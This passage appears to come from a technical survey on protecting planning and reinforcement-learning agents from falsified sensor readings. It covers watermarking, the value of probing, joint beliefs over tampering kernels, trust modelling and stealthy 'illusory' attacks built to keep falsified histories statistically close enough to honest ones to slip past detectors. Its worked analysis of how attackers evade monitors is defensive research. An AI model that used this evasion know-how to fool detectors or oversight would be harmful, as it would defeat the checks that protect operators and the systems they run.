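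*Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) simulated a system in which the watermark raised this cost by 40%. The evidence generated by a replay shrank towards zero over time without the watermark, but with it the evidence stayed above a floor that rises in proportion to the watermark's variance. A 40% increase is large for a plant that is almost never under attack.

Some engineers avoid the loss of reward by adding the watermark to the sensor readings instead and filtering it out before the controller uses them. Naha and colleagues point out that this may fail if the attacker takes over the sensor and substitutes false readings before the watermark is added.

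#### A deceiver who models the system

Knowing how the watermark is generated doesn't help an attacker much. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) explains that false readings are independent of the watermark, so the controller can detect them even if the attacker knows the watermark's statistics. To avoid detection, the attacker would need the actual random values. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) considers a dishonest sensor that knows the control law and could work out every command if there were no watermark. The watermark prevents this because the sensor cannot separate it from the random disturbances in the machine.

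This protection ends if the deceiver can read the commands as the controller sends them. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system, what data they can read and what they can disrupt. An attacker who is strong in all these respects can feed the live commands, including the watermark, into a simulation of the machine and send the controller the simulated readings. These readings respond to the watermark as honest ones would. If the simulation is exact and includes every command, the falsified history has the same distribution as an honest one, and no detector can do better than guessing.

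*Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* notes that earlier watermark designs assumed attackers would not read the live commands. It proposes a more robust watermark for an attacker who knows the system but can read only some of the live commands and sensor readings. Naha and colleagues keep a strict form of the older assumption, in which the attacker knows the full model of the system and controller but cannot access the control signal. A defender who relies on watermarking therefore has to protect the commands at least as well as the sensors.

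#### Watermarks that adapt

Most early designs fixed the watermark's strength in advance and assumed a linear machine. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that adjusts the strength during operation, for machine tools whose behaviour is nonlinear and changes over time. The policy receives a running probability that an attack is under way, and its reward balances detection against energy use and control performance. In tests on an emulated industrial controller, a simulated spring system and a physical motor, Aftabi and colleagues report rapid detection and a better balance among these aims than with fixed-strength watermarks.

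Parameshwaran and colleagues extended the method to a robot that steers by camera. One neural network compresses each image into 64 numbers, and another predicts those numbers four frames ahead from the commands the robot has sent, including the watermark. In simulation, an arm reached for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and the attacker replaced the live images with recorded ones. Without the watermark, the detector caught none of 30 replays. With it, the detector caught 29, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and in the other run it raised the alarm before the replay began.

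The watermark also produced false alarms in 6 of 30 honest runs, compared with none without it. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 39%. The policy that set the watermark's strength was trained on replay attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the method would handle another kind of falsification.

### When a probe is worth its cost

A listen costs a point, a second microphone has a price, and a watermark makes a machine run less well. The agent should pay only if the result could lead it to a better decision, and only if the expected gain is larger than the price. Let $p$ be its probability that the readings are falsified, $V(p)$ the expected return from the best decision it can make with that belief, and $p_z$ its belief after the probe gives result $z$. It should probe when

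$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(p_z)\big] - V(p) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the probe.

Suppose the lead-of-two agent has one game left and suspects that its microphone readings are inverted. It can trust the microphone or reverse every reading. The right choice earns 6.4 points on average and the wrong one loses 21.8, so it should trust the microphone unless inversion is more likely than not. Suppose also that after opening a door, it can give up one point to listen again while the tiger is in plain view.

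If the agent started with a suspicion of 1% and has just met the tiger, its suspicion is now 24%. Without a check, it would trust the microphone and expect −0.5 points from the last game. A check gives a wrong reading with probability 0.32, which raises the agent's suspicion to 65%, so it reverses the readings. A right reading lowers its suspicion to 5%, so it keeps trusting the microphone. With the check, its expected return is 2.2 points before the one-point penalty for listening. The gain of 2.7 points exceeds the penalty, so the agent should listen.

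If the agent has just opened the safe door instead, its suspicion has fallen from 1% to 0.03%. A wrong reading would raise that suspicion only to about 0.2%, and the agent would still trust the microphone. The check is worth nothing because neither result can change the agent's decision.

Several checks together can be worthwhile even if one alone is not, but their total benefit is limited. Removing all doubt about inversion saves 28.2 points per game with probability $p$. At a suspicion of 1%, the expected saving is 0.28 points per game, so a perfect check that lowered the score by one point would have to protect at least four games to make up for it. At 0.03%, it would have to protect more than a hundred. These figures are for an agent that would otherwise never discover the inversion. An agent that sees its rewards would probably discover it after a loss or two, so probing is most valuable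 to agents whose rewards are hidden or delayed.

Naha and colleagues arrive at the same rule for watermarks. Their controller updates the probability $p$ of an attack at every step and adds a watermark to the next command only if

$$B_0(p) - B_1(p) \geq \lambda_e(1-p)$$

Here $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the expected future penalties without and with the watermark, and $\lambda_e$ is the penalty for using it. The factor $1-p$ appears because the watermark is penalized only while there is no attack. In the paper's simulations, the best policy usually had two thresholds. The controller switched the watermark on when $p$ passed the lower threshold and raised the alarm when $p$ passed the higher one. The paper gives no formal proof that this holds in general, and a high $\lambda_e$ could produce one threshold or three.

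This policy added about 99% less control cost than an always-on watermark of the same strength, but detection took about 35% longer. That trade-off would be good for most plants, though a permanent watermark might be better where a few seconds of false readings could cause an explosion.

A policy that waits for suspicion will still eventually check for a replay that leaves no passive trace. The controller's calculation allows for a small chance that an attack begins at any step, so without evidence either way, $p$ slowly rises until it passes the lower threshold and the controller switches the watermark on.

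## Responding to suspected deception, and counting the reward saved

An alarm saves no reward unless the agent then acts differently. If a lead-of-two agent discovers the inverting kernel but keeps following its rule, it still loses 28.2 points per game. The reward it can save depends on the best policy available to an agent that knows the kernel, and for some kernels that policy is barely better than the agent's existing rule.

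### Recoverable and irrecoverable loss

Let $V_0$ be the agent's average return with honest readings. Under kernel $K$, let $U_K$ be the return of an agent that suspects nothing, and $I_K$ the return of an agent that knows the kernel and responds as well as it can. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$V_0 - U_K = (I_K - U_K) + (V_0 - I_K)$$

The recoverable loss is $I_K - U_K$, the return that the agent would regain by knowing the kernel. The irrecoverable loss is $V_0 - I_K$, which remains even then. In the Tiger problem $V_0$ is 6.4. (All the Tiger figures here and below are derived, without discounting.)

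| Kernel | Unsuspecting agent | Agent that knows the kernel | Its best policy | Recoverable loss | Irrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-adding | −3.1 | −3.0 | Listen once, then open | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Always "left" | −7.0 | −5.0 | Open a door at once | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Random | −9.0 | −5.0 | Open a door at once | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| Inverting | −21.8 | 6.4 | Reverse every reading | 28.2 | 0 |
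| Always-false | −22.0 | 9.0 | Listen once, open the door named | 31.0 | −2.6 |

An agent that knows its readings are inverted can flip each one back and recover all the information in the true reading. Under the random kernel, each reading is a coin toss that carries no information about the tiger, so the agent can do no better than stop listening and guess which door to open. This saves the four points it was losing on worthless readings. Under the noise-adding kernel, the readings are poor but still worth one listen, and knowing about the noise gains the agent less than a tenth of a point.

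The kernels that are easiest to detect are not always the ones whose detection saves the most reward. The kernel that always reports "left" leaves the most evidence in the readings, but only 2.0 of the 13.4 points of lost reward are recoverable. The inverting kernel leaves no trace in the readings if the prior is even, yet the whole loss it causes is recoverable.

An agent that responds to a detector only by changing its policy can recover no more than the recoverable loss. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states the same limit for an agent that sees the state but has to learn how the world behaves. On average, such an agent does no better than one that knew the true model from the start. If an alarm leads someone to repair the microphone, the irrecoverable part of the loss is recovered too. For the noise-adding kernel, repair is practically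 the only useful response.

### Why a garbled reading cannot help

A classical result in statistics explains why the irrecoverable loss is zero or positive for four of the five kernels. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is at least as informative as another if, for every way of scoring decisions, any risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell's theorem is that this holds exactly when garbling the first experiment can produce the second. Garbling means passing an experiment's result through a random rule that does not depend on the true state.

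A kernel that takes only the reading as input is a garbling. An agent with an honest microphone could apply the kernel to its own readings as they arrive and follow any policy meant for falsified readings, with the same average return. So no policy for falsified readings can beat the best policy for honest readings, whatever the rewards and the prior.

The loss is zero when the agent can recover every original reading, as it can when the deceiver inverts them all. A garbling that is mathematically invertible can still cause a loss, because the agent has to choose a door in each game and so needs to recover individual readings. If a deceiver flips 35.7% of readings, an agent that knows the rate can work out from many games how often the original reading was "left", but it can't restore any single reading because it doesn't know which ones were flipped.

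The theorem doesn't cover the always-false kernel, because that kernel depends on the tiger's position as well as on the reading. To make every reading false, the deceiver must always report the opposite of the tiger's true position. An agent that knows this can reverse each reading to locate the tiger exactly, and it earns 9.0 points, 2.6 more than with an honest microphone. In Blackwell's terms, the honest microphone is a garbling of the always-false one, since reversing the always-false readings and then flipping 15% of them at random produces honest readings.

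This makes the always-false kernel a risky choice for a deceiver. It lowers an unsuspecting agent's reward by only 0.2 points more than inversion does, and its readings give the agent more information once the agent discovers the deception. A deceiver who expects discovery would do better to send coin tosses, which hold an informed agent to −5. No kernel can push the reward lower, because an informed agent can always get −5 by ignoring its readings.

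### Acting on a suspicion

An agent seldom knows the kernel. Suppose it gives inversion a probability of $p$, and has one game left. It can trust the readings under the lead-of-two rule, reverse them under the same rule, or open a door at once without listening:

$$\text{trust: } 6.4 - 28.2p \qquad \text{open at once: } -5 \qquad \text{reverse: } -21.8 + 28.2p$$

Trusting is best while $p$ is below about 0.40, and reversing is best above about 0.60. Between those values, the agent should open a door at once. At $p = 0.5$ a reading gives no information about the tiger, because it is as likely to be backwards as not, so the 2.7 listens the rule needs on average are wasted.

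These boundaries apply only to the three responses compared, and an agent with more options should change its response more gradually. Listening once and then opening a door beats the lead-of-two rule when $p$ exceeds 0.27, and beats opening immediately until $p$ reaches 0.45. So as suspicion grows, the best agent first listens less, then stops listening, then starts listening again but reverses the readings.

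These boundaries follow from the rewards, so a harsher penalty for opening the tiger's door would change them. Unlike the alarm thresholds in the sequential tests, they were not set by choosing a false-alarm rate.

### Putting the kernel into the belief

With several games to come, the agent also has to consider what each response will teach it. It can do so by treating the kernel as part of the hidden state. Let $k$ stand for the active kernel, with $k = 0$ for honest readings, and let $M(k'|k)$ be the probability that kernel $k$ gives way to kernel $k'$ at the next step. The agent's belief now covers pairs $(s,k)$, and Bayes' rule gives the joint update:

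$$b'(s',k') = \eta\; O_{k'}(o|s',a) \sum_{s,k} T(s'|s,a)\,M(k'|k)\,b(s,k)$$

Here $O_{k'}$ is the set of reading probabilities after applying kernel $k'$. The rest is the ordinary belief update over more states, so the result is again a POMDP.

In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) use the same construction for a related problem, in which the agent sees the state but the rules of the world may change at an unknown time. They expand the state to include an index of the current rules, which makes the problem a POMDP where only the index is hidden.

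The Tiger problem has four hidden states when the microphone can be either accurate or inverted. Suppose the agent assigns a 1% probability to inversion and hears "left" twice.

| | Honest | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.9601 | 0.0003 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0299 | 0.0097 |

The total probability of inversion is still 1%, because listening alone can't expose inversion. But it now depends on where the tiger is. If the tiger is on the left, inversion is almost ruled out, and if it is on the right, inversion has a probability of 0.0097/0.0396, or 24%. The agent opens the right-hand door. If it finds the tiger there, it rules out the top row, where the tiger is on the left, and the probability of inversion becomes 24%.

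An agent that kept separate beliefs about the tiger and the microphone would lose the link between them. After meeting the tiger, it would still assign a 1% probability to the microphone being inverted. The agent therefore needs a joint belief about both, and it has to treat what it finds behind the door as an observation.

#### Trust, probing and withdrawal without a threshold

Planning in the enlarged POMDP works as in any other. The value of a belief is the best that any action can achieve, counting both its immediate reward and the value of the belief that it leads to:

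$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o|b,a)\, V(b'_{a,o}) \Big]$$

The second term rewards an action for what it reveals, so the agent can probe the microphone without being given a rule for probing. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and two games remain. Opening a door at once in both games has an expected return of −10. If the agent instead listens in the first game until one side leads by two, the readings don't help it choose a door, and its expected return from that game drops from −5 to −7.7. But whichever door it opens, the outcome shows with 97% certainty whether the microphone is honest or inverted, which raises its expected return from the second game from −5 to 5.6. The expected total is then −2.1.

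A planner that considers only the current game can get stuck opening doors without listening. Suppose the agent assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance per game that inversion begins and then continues. After a long run of safe doors, its suspicion settles at about 0.1%. One meeting with the tiger raises it to 3%, and another straight afterwards raises it to 52%. At that level, opening a door at once is best for a single game, but it gives no evidence about the microphone. The agent would keep doing so, earning −5 per game, for about 52 games, until the small chance of inversion added at each game raised its suspicion past 55%. One more game of listening would probably have shown whether the microphone was inverted.

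Exact planning is often too slow, so Banerjee and colleagues propose a faster rule with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the agent follows its usual policy. Between the two, it takes the action that gives the most evidence, and above the higher one, it switches to the best policy for the changed world. They chose both thresholds to maximise reward, observing that a false alarm has no separate meaning in such a problem.

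The two-threshold rule was tested on a shop that orders stock to meet random demand, where the pattern of demand changes at some point. With room for 20 units and a penalty of 100 for each unit of lost demand, an agent that knew when the change happened had an average discounted cost of 4,057. The cost was 923 higher with a single alarm threshold and 522 higher with the two-threshold rule. Across the six settings tested, probing removed between 29% and 43% of the extra cost of the single threshold.

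The rule also beat an approximate solver for the enlarged POMDP in all six settings, and in two of them the solver did worse than the single threshold. An exact solution could do worse than either rule only by chance in the simulations, so the solver's losses come from the approximation, but an engineer will have to use an approximation too. The comparison favours probing partly because the shop's usual policy is uninformative. In the setting described, it produced less than a third of the evidence per step that the most revealing orders would have.

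#### What the larger belief costs

A short list of kernels adds little computation. With honest readings and the five kernels in the table, the Tiger problem has 12 hidden states instead of two, however long the agent plays.

A longer list takes more computation, and an agent with no list has to learn the reading probabilities itself. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, let the agent do this by adding counts to the hidden state. Each count records how often an observation has occurred in a given state after a given action, and the agent estimates the observation's probability as its share of the total. Because the state is hidden, the agent can't know the true counts and has to keep a belief over them. The number of combinations of state and counts with non-zero probability can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic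 Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the enlarged problem remains finite if the number of steps is limited, but it can still be far too large to solve.

Ross and colleagues tested their agent on the Tiger problem with an unknown hearing accuracy. The agent started with counts equivalent to five correct and three wrong readings for each tiger position, which implies an accuracy of 62.5%, while the true accuracy was 85%. Its estimates and returns improved over 100 games. It did well even when it kept only the two most probable combinations after each step, while a version that kept a random sample needed 64 to improve on its starting model.

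The microphone in their experiment was usually right, and the method would do badly with an inverted one, which is usually wrong. The starting counts give a truth rate of 0.85 about 1,000 times as much weight as a truth rate of 0.15. Listening can't change that ratio, and the belief update doesn't use rewards. The agent would therefore grow more confident that it hears correctly 85% of the time.

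Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give a general form of this warning, that the agent's belief about the counts may not come to reflect the true probabilities, even though the true counts will. They also made the method practical for larger problems by adapting POMCP, the simulation planner that Zhang and Zhu used for their rover. One way they save computation is to draw a complete model at the start of each simulated future and keep it to the end, which avoids copying and updating the counts along the way. They prove that this gives the same result with enough simulations.

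With a list of kernels, each particle only needs a label for its kernel. However, random sampling can drop unlikely kernels. If a kernel has a probability of 0.1% and the planner draws 1,000 particles at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them has that kernel's label, and the planner then can't raise the kernel's probability later. Keeping a separate, weighted collection of particles for each kernel avoids this.

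### Priors and missing kernels

In the Tiger problem with visible rewards, the agent's initial estimate of the probability that its readings are inverted has a limited effect. Each loss multiplies the odds of inversion by 32.1, so an agent that starts at 10% begins to reverse its readings after one loss, one that starts at 1% after two, and one that starts at 0.01% after three. If the readings are in fact inverted, making the prior about 30 times smaller therefore leads to roughly one more lost game, or 28 fewer points.

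No evidence can raise a prior of zero. If the agent never sees its rewards and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the agent's suspicion that its observations are inverted stays at the prior the designer chose, and that choice determines how the agent responds.

A kernel missing from the list has a prior of zero, and how much reward the agent loses as a result depends on whether a listed kernel calls for a similar response. Suppose the list contains only honest readings and inversion. If the real kernel is always-false, the agent soon concludes that its readings are inverted and reverses them, which earns 8 points per game. The correct diagnosis would earn 9, so the agent loses only 1 point per game.

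If the real kernel is random, the agent meets the tiger half the time. Each safe door strengthens whichever assumption the agent is acting on and each loss weakens it, so the agent drifts indefinitely between believing its observations are honest and believing they are inverted. Starting from 1%, its suspicion can move to 24% or 91% but never enters the range where it would open a door at once. It earns −9 per game whichever assumption it favors, the same as if it had never suspected anything. Adding the random kernel to the list of kernels it considers would let it improve to −5.

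A designer can cover several kernels by letting $k$ be a truth rate with, say, 21 values from 0 to 1. This includes the noise-adding, random, inverting and always-false kernels, but not the one that always reports "left". The passive test of total surprise can show whether the list of kernels is incomplete, because surprise will then stay high even under the best-fitting kernel. The matrix $M$ also models kernel changes as random, which is wrong for a deceiver who watches the agent and reacts to its policy.

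### Trust as part of the hidden state

*The Trust-based Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Seymour, 2009) is an early application of these ideas to treacherous partners. It starts from a kind of POMDP in which each agent's hidden state includes models of the other agents, and adds a trust rating for every agent. Each agent can then plan for partners who cooperate while the stakes are low and betray it when the stakes rise. These partners deceive through their promises and actions rather than by tampering with a sensor, but deciding when to believe them is much the same problem.

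In *Responding to Sneaky Agents in Multi-agent Domains*, Seymour and Peterson tested the model on a cooperative Tiger game. Before each turn, two agents make a non-binding agreement on which door to open. If both open the door with the reward, the reward doubles for the next game. If one opens the tiger's door, it gets double the reward and the other receives a penalty. Either agent can reset the reward to its starting level, which ends the temptation to betray. An agent's willingness to cooperate changes at random moments.

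| Method | Average reward (scaled) | Cooperate | Betray | Redeem | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with trust ratings | 1.00 | 79.5% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Planning without trust ratings | 0.57 | 70.0% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Trust vector | 0.86 | 73.1% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 21.4% |

"Redeem" means accepting a penalty to win back the partner's trust. The trust vector is a simpler method that keeps a fading record of past behaviour. It led to less than half as many betrayals as planning with trust ratings but earned 14% less, because its agents kept resetting a game that was going well. The gap between planning with and without trust ratings is harder to interpret, because the agents without ratings never used the reset. Some of their loss may come from lacking a safe option rather than from misjudging their partners.

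Seymour's larger experiment, in which agents defend a building together, separates the value of knowing whom to trust from the value of planning with that knowledge. When agents had a 10% chance of changing allegiance, those that planned five steps ahead averaged 1,667 points, and those with a trust vector averaged −136. The same trust model looking only one step ahead averaged −57, and at higher rates of change it also stayed close to the trust vector. So most of the gain came from planning ahead. (The thesis puts the overall advantage at 3.8 times the reward, but its own averages match that figure only at the highest rate of change, and only as the size of the increase.)

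Seymour's design differs from the joint belief in that it updates trust separately, before the belief about the state. One reason is that full joint tracking multiplies the number of states by 27 with two agents and three levels of trust, and the number grows exponentially with more agents. Another reason is that an agent with a joint belief may refuse to cooperate. In his example, the agent is 90% sure it can trust its partner, cooperation earns 10, betrayal loses 100 and working alone earns 1. The expected return from cooperating is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent works alone.

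Working alone is correct with those payoffs and only one decision to make, so the joint belief doesn't seem to be at fault. If many decisions remain, cooperating once may be worth the risk for what it reveals, and a planner that looks ahead can account for this. Separate updates also lose the link between the state and the source's honesty that made the Tiger agent suspicious after one loss. The computation they save may well justify this loss for large groups of agents, but not for one sensor and a handful of kernels.

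### Counting the total loss

The damage from an episode of deception depends on how fast the agent reacts, how well it reacts, and how often it reacts to nothing. Suppose the falsification lasts for $N$ games and the agent raises the alarm after $D$ of them. Then

$$\text{total loss} = \ell\,D + r\,(N-D) + F\,c$$

where $\ell$ is the loss per game before the alarm, $r$ is the residual loss per game afterwards, $F$ is the number of false alarms and $c$ is the cost of each. An agent that never reacts loses $\ell N$, so the reward that detection saves is

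$$(\ell - r)(N - D) - F\,c$$

With the best response, $\ell - r$ is the recoverable loss per game, but it can be negative if the agent responds poorly. Suppose an agent under the noise-adding kernel correctly concludes that its readings are falsified, but wrongly guesses that they are inverted and reverses them. Its truth rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and its average return falls by 11.5 points per game, from −3.1 to −14.6.

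False alarms can also make a detector worse than having none. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 honest games and then 200 under the random kernel, using the CUSUM test designed for that kernel. After an alarm, it opens doors without listening. Ten games later, someone inspects the microphone and can tell the agent whether the readings are honest, but can't repair the microphone. Each false alarm therefore loses 11.4 points per game for ten games, or 114 points in total, while each falsified game after a correct alarm saves 4 points.

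| Average time between false alarms | Detection delay | Saved after the alarm | Lost to false alarms | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 games | 17 games | 732 | 1,141 | −409 |
| 1,000 games | 25 games | 700 | 114 | 586 |
| 10,000 games | 34 games | 664 | 11 | 653 |
| 100,000 games | 42 games | 632 | 1 | 631 |

The most sensitive detector finds the deception twice as fast as the one with 10,000 games between false alarms, but the agent would be better off without it. A more sensitive detector lowers return whenever the extra false alarms lose more reward than the shorter delay saves. Here each game of delay loses only 4 points, so waiting longer does little harm. If the inspection came immediately after the alarm, $c$ would be close to zero and the most sensitive detector would give the highest return.

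Under the inverting kernel, the same 200 games turn out quite differently. An agent that watches its rewards, and allows for a one-in-a-thousand chance per game that inversion begins, needs about three losses before it is confident enough to reverse its readings. By then it has lost about 90 points, and reversing them avoids the remaining loss of about 5,500. If the microphone's readings aren't falsified, three losses in a row happen only about once in 36,000 games. Even several false alarms would lose little reward compared with what detection saves, since the next few doors would correct the mistake.

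### Safe options

A suspicious agent can limit its loss by switching to an option that earns a known return without relying on the readings. If that option is worth $V_{\text{safe}}$, the agent loses at most $V_0 - V_{\text{safe}}$ after switching, even if the active kernel is not on its list.

The rover in RockSample has such an option, because it can drive to the exit and collect 10 points without checking any rocks or having to identify the kernel. Zhang and Zhu's rover earned 23.4 points with unfalsified readings, so a rover that ignores its sensor loses at most 13.4. A rover that doesn't suspect deception keeps sampling bad rocks that look good, so its loss has no such limit.

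Withdrawing also gives up any reward the rover could still have earned. Under the always-false kernel, a rover that knows the readings are always false has a perfect sensor, so withdrawing loses it more than 13 points per game. Withdrawing makes sense when the readings are probably worthless, or when the rover can't tell which way they are wrong and can't find out without giving up too much reward.

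The value of the safe option depends on the rewards. In Zhang and Zhu's Tiger game, the safe option is to choose a door blindly, which is worth −5. In the original game, where an agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, a blind choice is worth −45. An agent with a useless microphone does better in that game if it never opens a door and keeps listening. It loses one point each time it listens, which adds up to a loss of 20 with a discount factor of 0.95.

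## When the deceiver limits the falsification to avoid detection

A detector can save reward without raising an alarm, because a deceiver who needs to stay hidden must avoid any falsification the detector would probably catch. The falsifications that remain may do less harm.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid between opposite corners. The trip takes 18 moves and each step at the goal earns a point, so the best possible return is 3. Each step into lava loses 20 points. Guards watch most of the grid, so the deceiver can interfere only in two unwatched regions. The agent's usual route passes through one of them, where false observations lead it into lava and lower its return to −100. An agent that knows which regions are unwatched can walk between them and still earn 3.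 Without the guards, the deceiver could interfere on every route, so they protect this agent even though they never catch anyone.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues replace the guards with a limit on statistical evidence. Let $P$ be the distribution of the agent's histories without falsification, and $Q_\nu$ their distribution when the deceiver follows the rule $\nu$, which may depend on the true state and on everything the agent has seen and done. An ε-illusory attack is a rule that solves

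$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(P\|Q_\nu) \le \varepsilon$$

The deceiver minimises the agent's expected return while keeping the KL divergence between honest and falsified histories at or below ε. With ε = 0 the attack is perfect, and no test on the histories can detect it. In some environments no perfect attack exists, so any falsification changes the distribution of histories. The histories contain actions and observations but not rewards, because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent can't see its rewards after training.

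Their smallest example has one step and two states, the first of which occurs a third of the time. Without deception, the agent sees the state, chooses the matching action and earns 1 on average. A deceiver who always shows it the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. To avoid detection, the deceiver has to show each state as often as it occurs. It can still show the second state whenever the first is real. But the second state occurs twice as often as the first, so the deceiver has to show it truthfully in half of the cases where it occurs. The agent's average return is then 1/6.

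These three returns are consistent with payoffs of 2 for the right action in the first state, 1/2 for the right action in the second, and 0 for a wrong action (derived). If both right actions earned 1, the stealthy deceiver could reduce the return only to 1/3. The need for stealth protects the agent less in the example than it would with equal payoffs, because the deceiver can concentrate its lies on the first state, which is rare and where a mistake loses more reward.

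Allowing a small divergence would let the deceiver do noticeably more harm. Always showing the wrong state has a divergence of 0.231 nats, but a limit of 0.057 nats lets the deceiver halve the return, from 1/6 to 1/12 (derived). Franzmeyer and colleagues put the divergence of the unlimited attack at about 0.11 nats, which doesn't match the value that follows from these probabilities.

The Tiger problem works the same way when the tiger is on the left in 70% of games. (All the Tiger figures in this section are derived.) An agent that listens once and then opens the other door earns an average of 4.5 points per game with honest readings. Inverting every reading lowers this to −16.5, but it also lowers the share of "left" readings from 64% to 36%. To keep that share at 64%, a deceiver who turns every "right" into "left" must also turn 56% of the "left" readings into "right". The agent then gets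 a correct reading 39% of the time, compared with 15% under full inversion, and averages −9.3 points. A detector that only counts "left" readings therefore saves the agent 7.2 points per game, even though the deceiver keeps the share unchanged and the detector detects nothing. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, inversion doesn't change the share, and the same detector saves nothing.

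### Tests on four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on simulated tasks in which an agent balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), holds a pendulum upright, or makes a one-legged or two-legged robot run (Hopper and HalfCheetah). The agents had finished training and did not adapt to the attacks. The detector was the one by Haider and colleagues, with a CUSUM rule set to raise a false alarm in 3% of episodes without an attack. Each result covers 200 episodes for each of five random seeds.

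For comparison, they ran an earlier kind of learned attack that limits how far it changes the observations but ignores whether successive observations are consistent with each other. The table shows the average return under the larger of two limits on the size of the changes, and the percentage of episodes in which the detector raised the alarm.

| Task | Honest | Earlier attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect attack |
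|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught nearly all the earlier attacks, but it flagged the illusory ones about as often as episodes without an attack, or less often. The ε-illusory attack did almost as much damage as the earlier one in CartPole and 66–71% as much (derived) in the other three tasks.

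The perfect attack first shows the agent a mirror image of the real starting state, then the states its own actions would have led to from there. In CartPole, the agent balances an imaginary pole while the real one falls. The attack did little harm in Hopper, and Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

In the pendulum task, the perfect attack did more damage than the ε-illusory one, but only the ε-illusory attack had to keep its changes small. Without that extra constraint, the best ε-illusory attack would do at least as much damage as the perfect one, since a perfect attack satisfies the limit for any ε.

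These tests don't show that the ε-illusory attacks have a small KL divergence. Franzmeyer and colleagues could compute the divergence exactly only in the one-step example. In the control tasks, they used a rougher measure of how far each false observation was from the state that should have come next. The detector also checked whether each state followed from the previous one, so it tested for the same inconsistency that the deceiver had learned to avoid. The researchers adjusted the limit on the attack to the detector's sensitivity in each task. A detector that examined longer patterns, or one the deceiver had not prepared for, might do better.

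The HalfCheetah results show a sign of such a pattern. The detector should have raised about 30 false alarms in 1,000 honest episodes, but it raised none in the ε-illusory episodes. The falsified observations were apparently too easy to predict. If that holds in general, about 95 episodes in a row without an alarm would give an agent 20-to-1 evidence of falsification (derived). For the same reason, the test of total surprise in the Tiger problem needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

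Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate-level students to watch short videos of CartPole and the pendulum and say whether each system behaved like the unfalsified one they had seen at the start.

| Videos | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|
| Honest | 34% |
| ε-illusory attack | 32% |
| Earlier learned attack | 81% |
| A second earlier attack (CartPole only) | 83% |

The students could not tell the illusory attacks from honest behaviour, but they were also poor detectors, with a false-alarm rate ten times that of the automatic detector. The study was also small. The published percentages are all consistent with nine judges, rather than ten, each watching six videos of each kind per task. With about 108 judgements each of honest and illusory videos, the study could have missed a difference of around ten percentage points (derived).

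Training an agent to withstand altered observations did not replace detection. Against the earlier attacks, averaging the agent's response over random noise improved performance by an average of 61% when the changes were small, but 15% when they were large. Training the agent against an adversary improved performance by 10% with small changes and 8% with large ones. The detector did better with large changes. In the pendulum task, its detection rate under the earlier attack rose from 76% with the smaller limit to 100% with the larger one.

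### What the damage score assumes

Franzmeyer and colleagues rank the attacks by how much reward each one removes, counting the loss as zero in every episode that the detector flags. The earlier attacks score close to zero, and the ε-illusory attacks score highest on average. This rule is a simple substitute for modeling the agent's response to an alarm, which could range from doing nothing to shutting down or searching for the attacker.

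The rule overstates how much reward detection saves. It treats every alarm as if it came before any harm and led to a response that recovers the whole loss. Under the earlier attack in CartPole, the pole falls after about nine steps, so an alarm at the end of the episode saves no reward. The rule also leaves out the reward the agent loses by reacting to the 3% of honest episodes that the detector flags.

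The ranking could reverse if we assume detection recovers only part of the damage. The earlier attack does more net harm than the ε-illusory one when detection recovers less than 35% of the damage in the pendulum task, 33% in HalfCheetah and 31% in Hopper (derived). A deceiver facing an agent that can recover less than this has no reason to hide. An agent facing the noise-adding kernel in the Tiger problem is in roughly that position, because it can recover almost none of the loss. In CartPole, the two attacks do such similar damage that hiding is worthwhile even if detection recovers less than 1%.

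The same figures give an estimate of how much reward the detector saves just by being present. If it makes the deceiver switch from the earlier attack to the ε-illusory one, the damage falls by 34% in the pendulum task, 33% in HalfCheetah and 29% in Hopper, but by only 0.3% in CartPole (derived). These percentages compare attacks found by a learning algorithm. The difference in damage between the most harmful attacks possible with and without the need to hide could be smaller or larger.

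### How stealth limits the loss when rewards are visible

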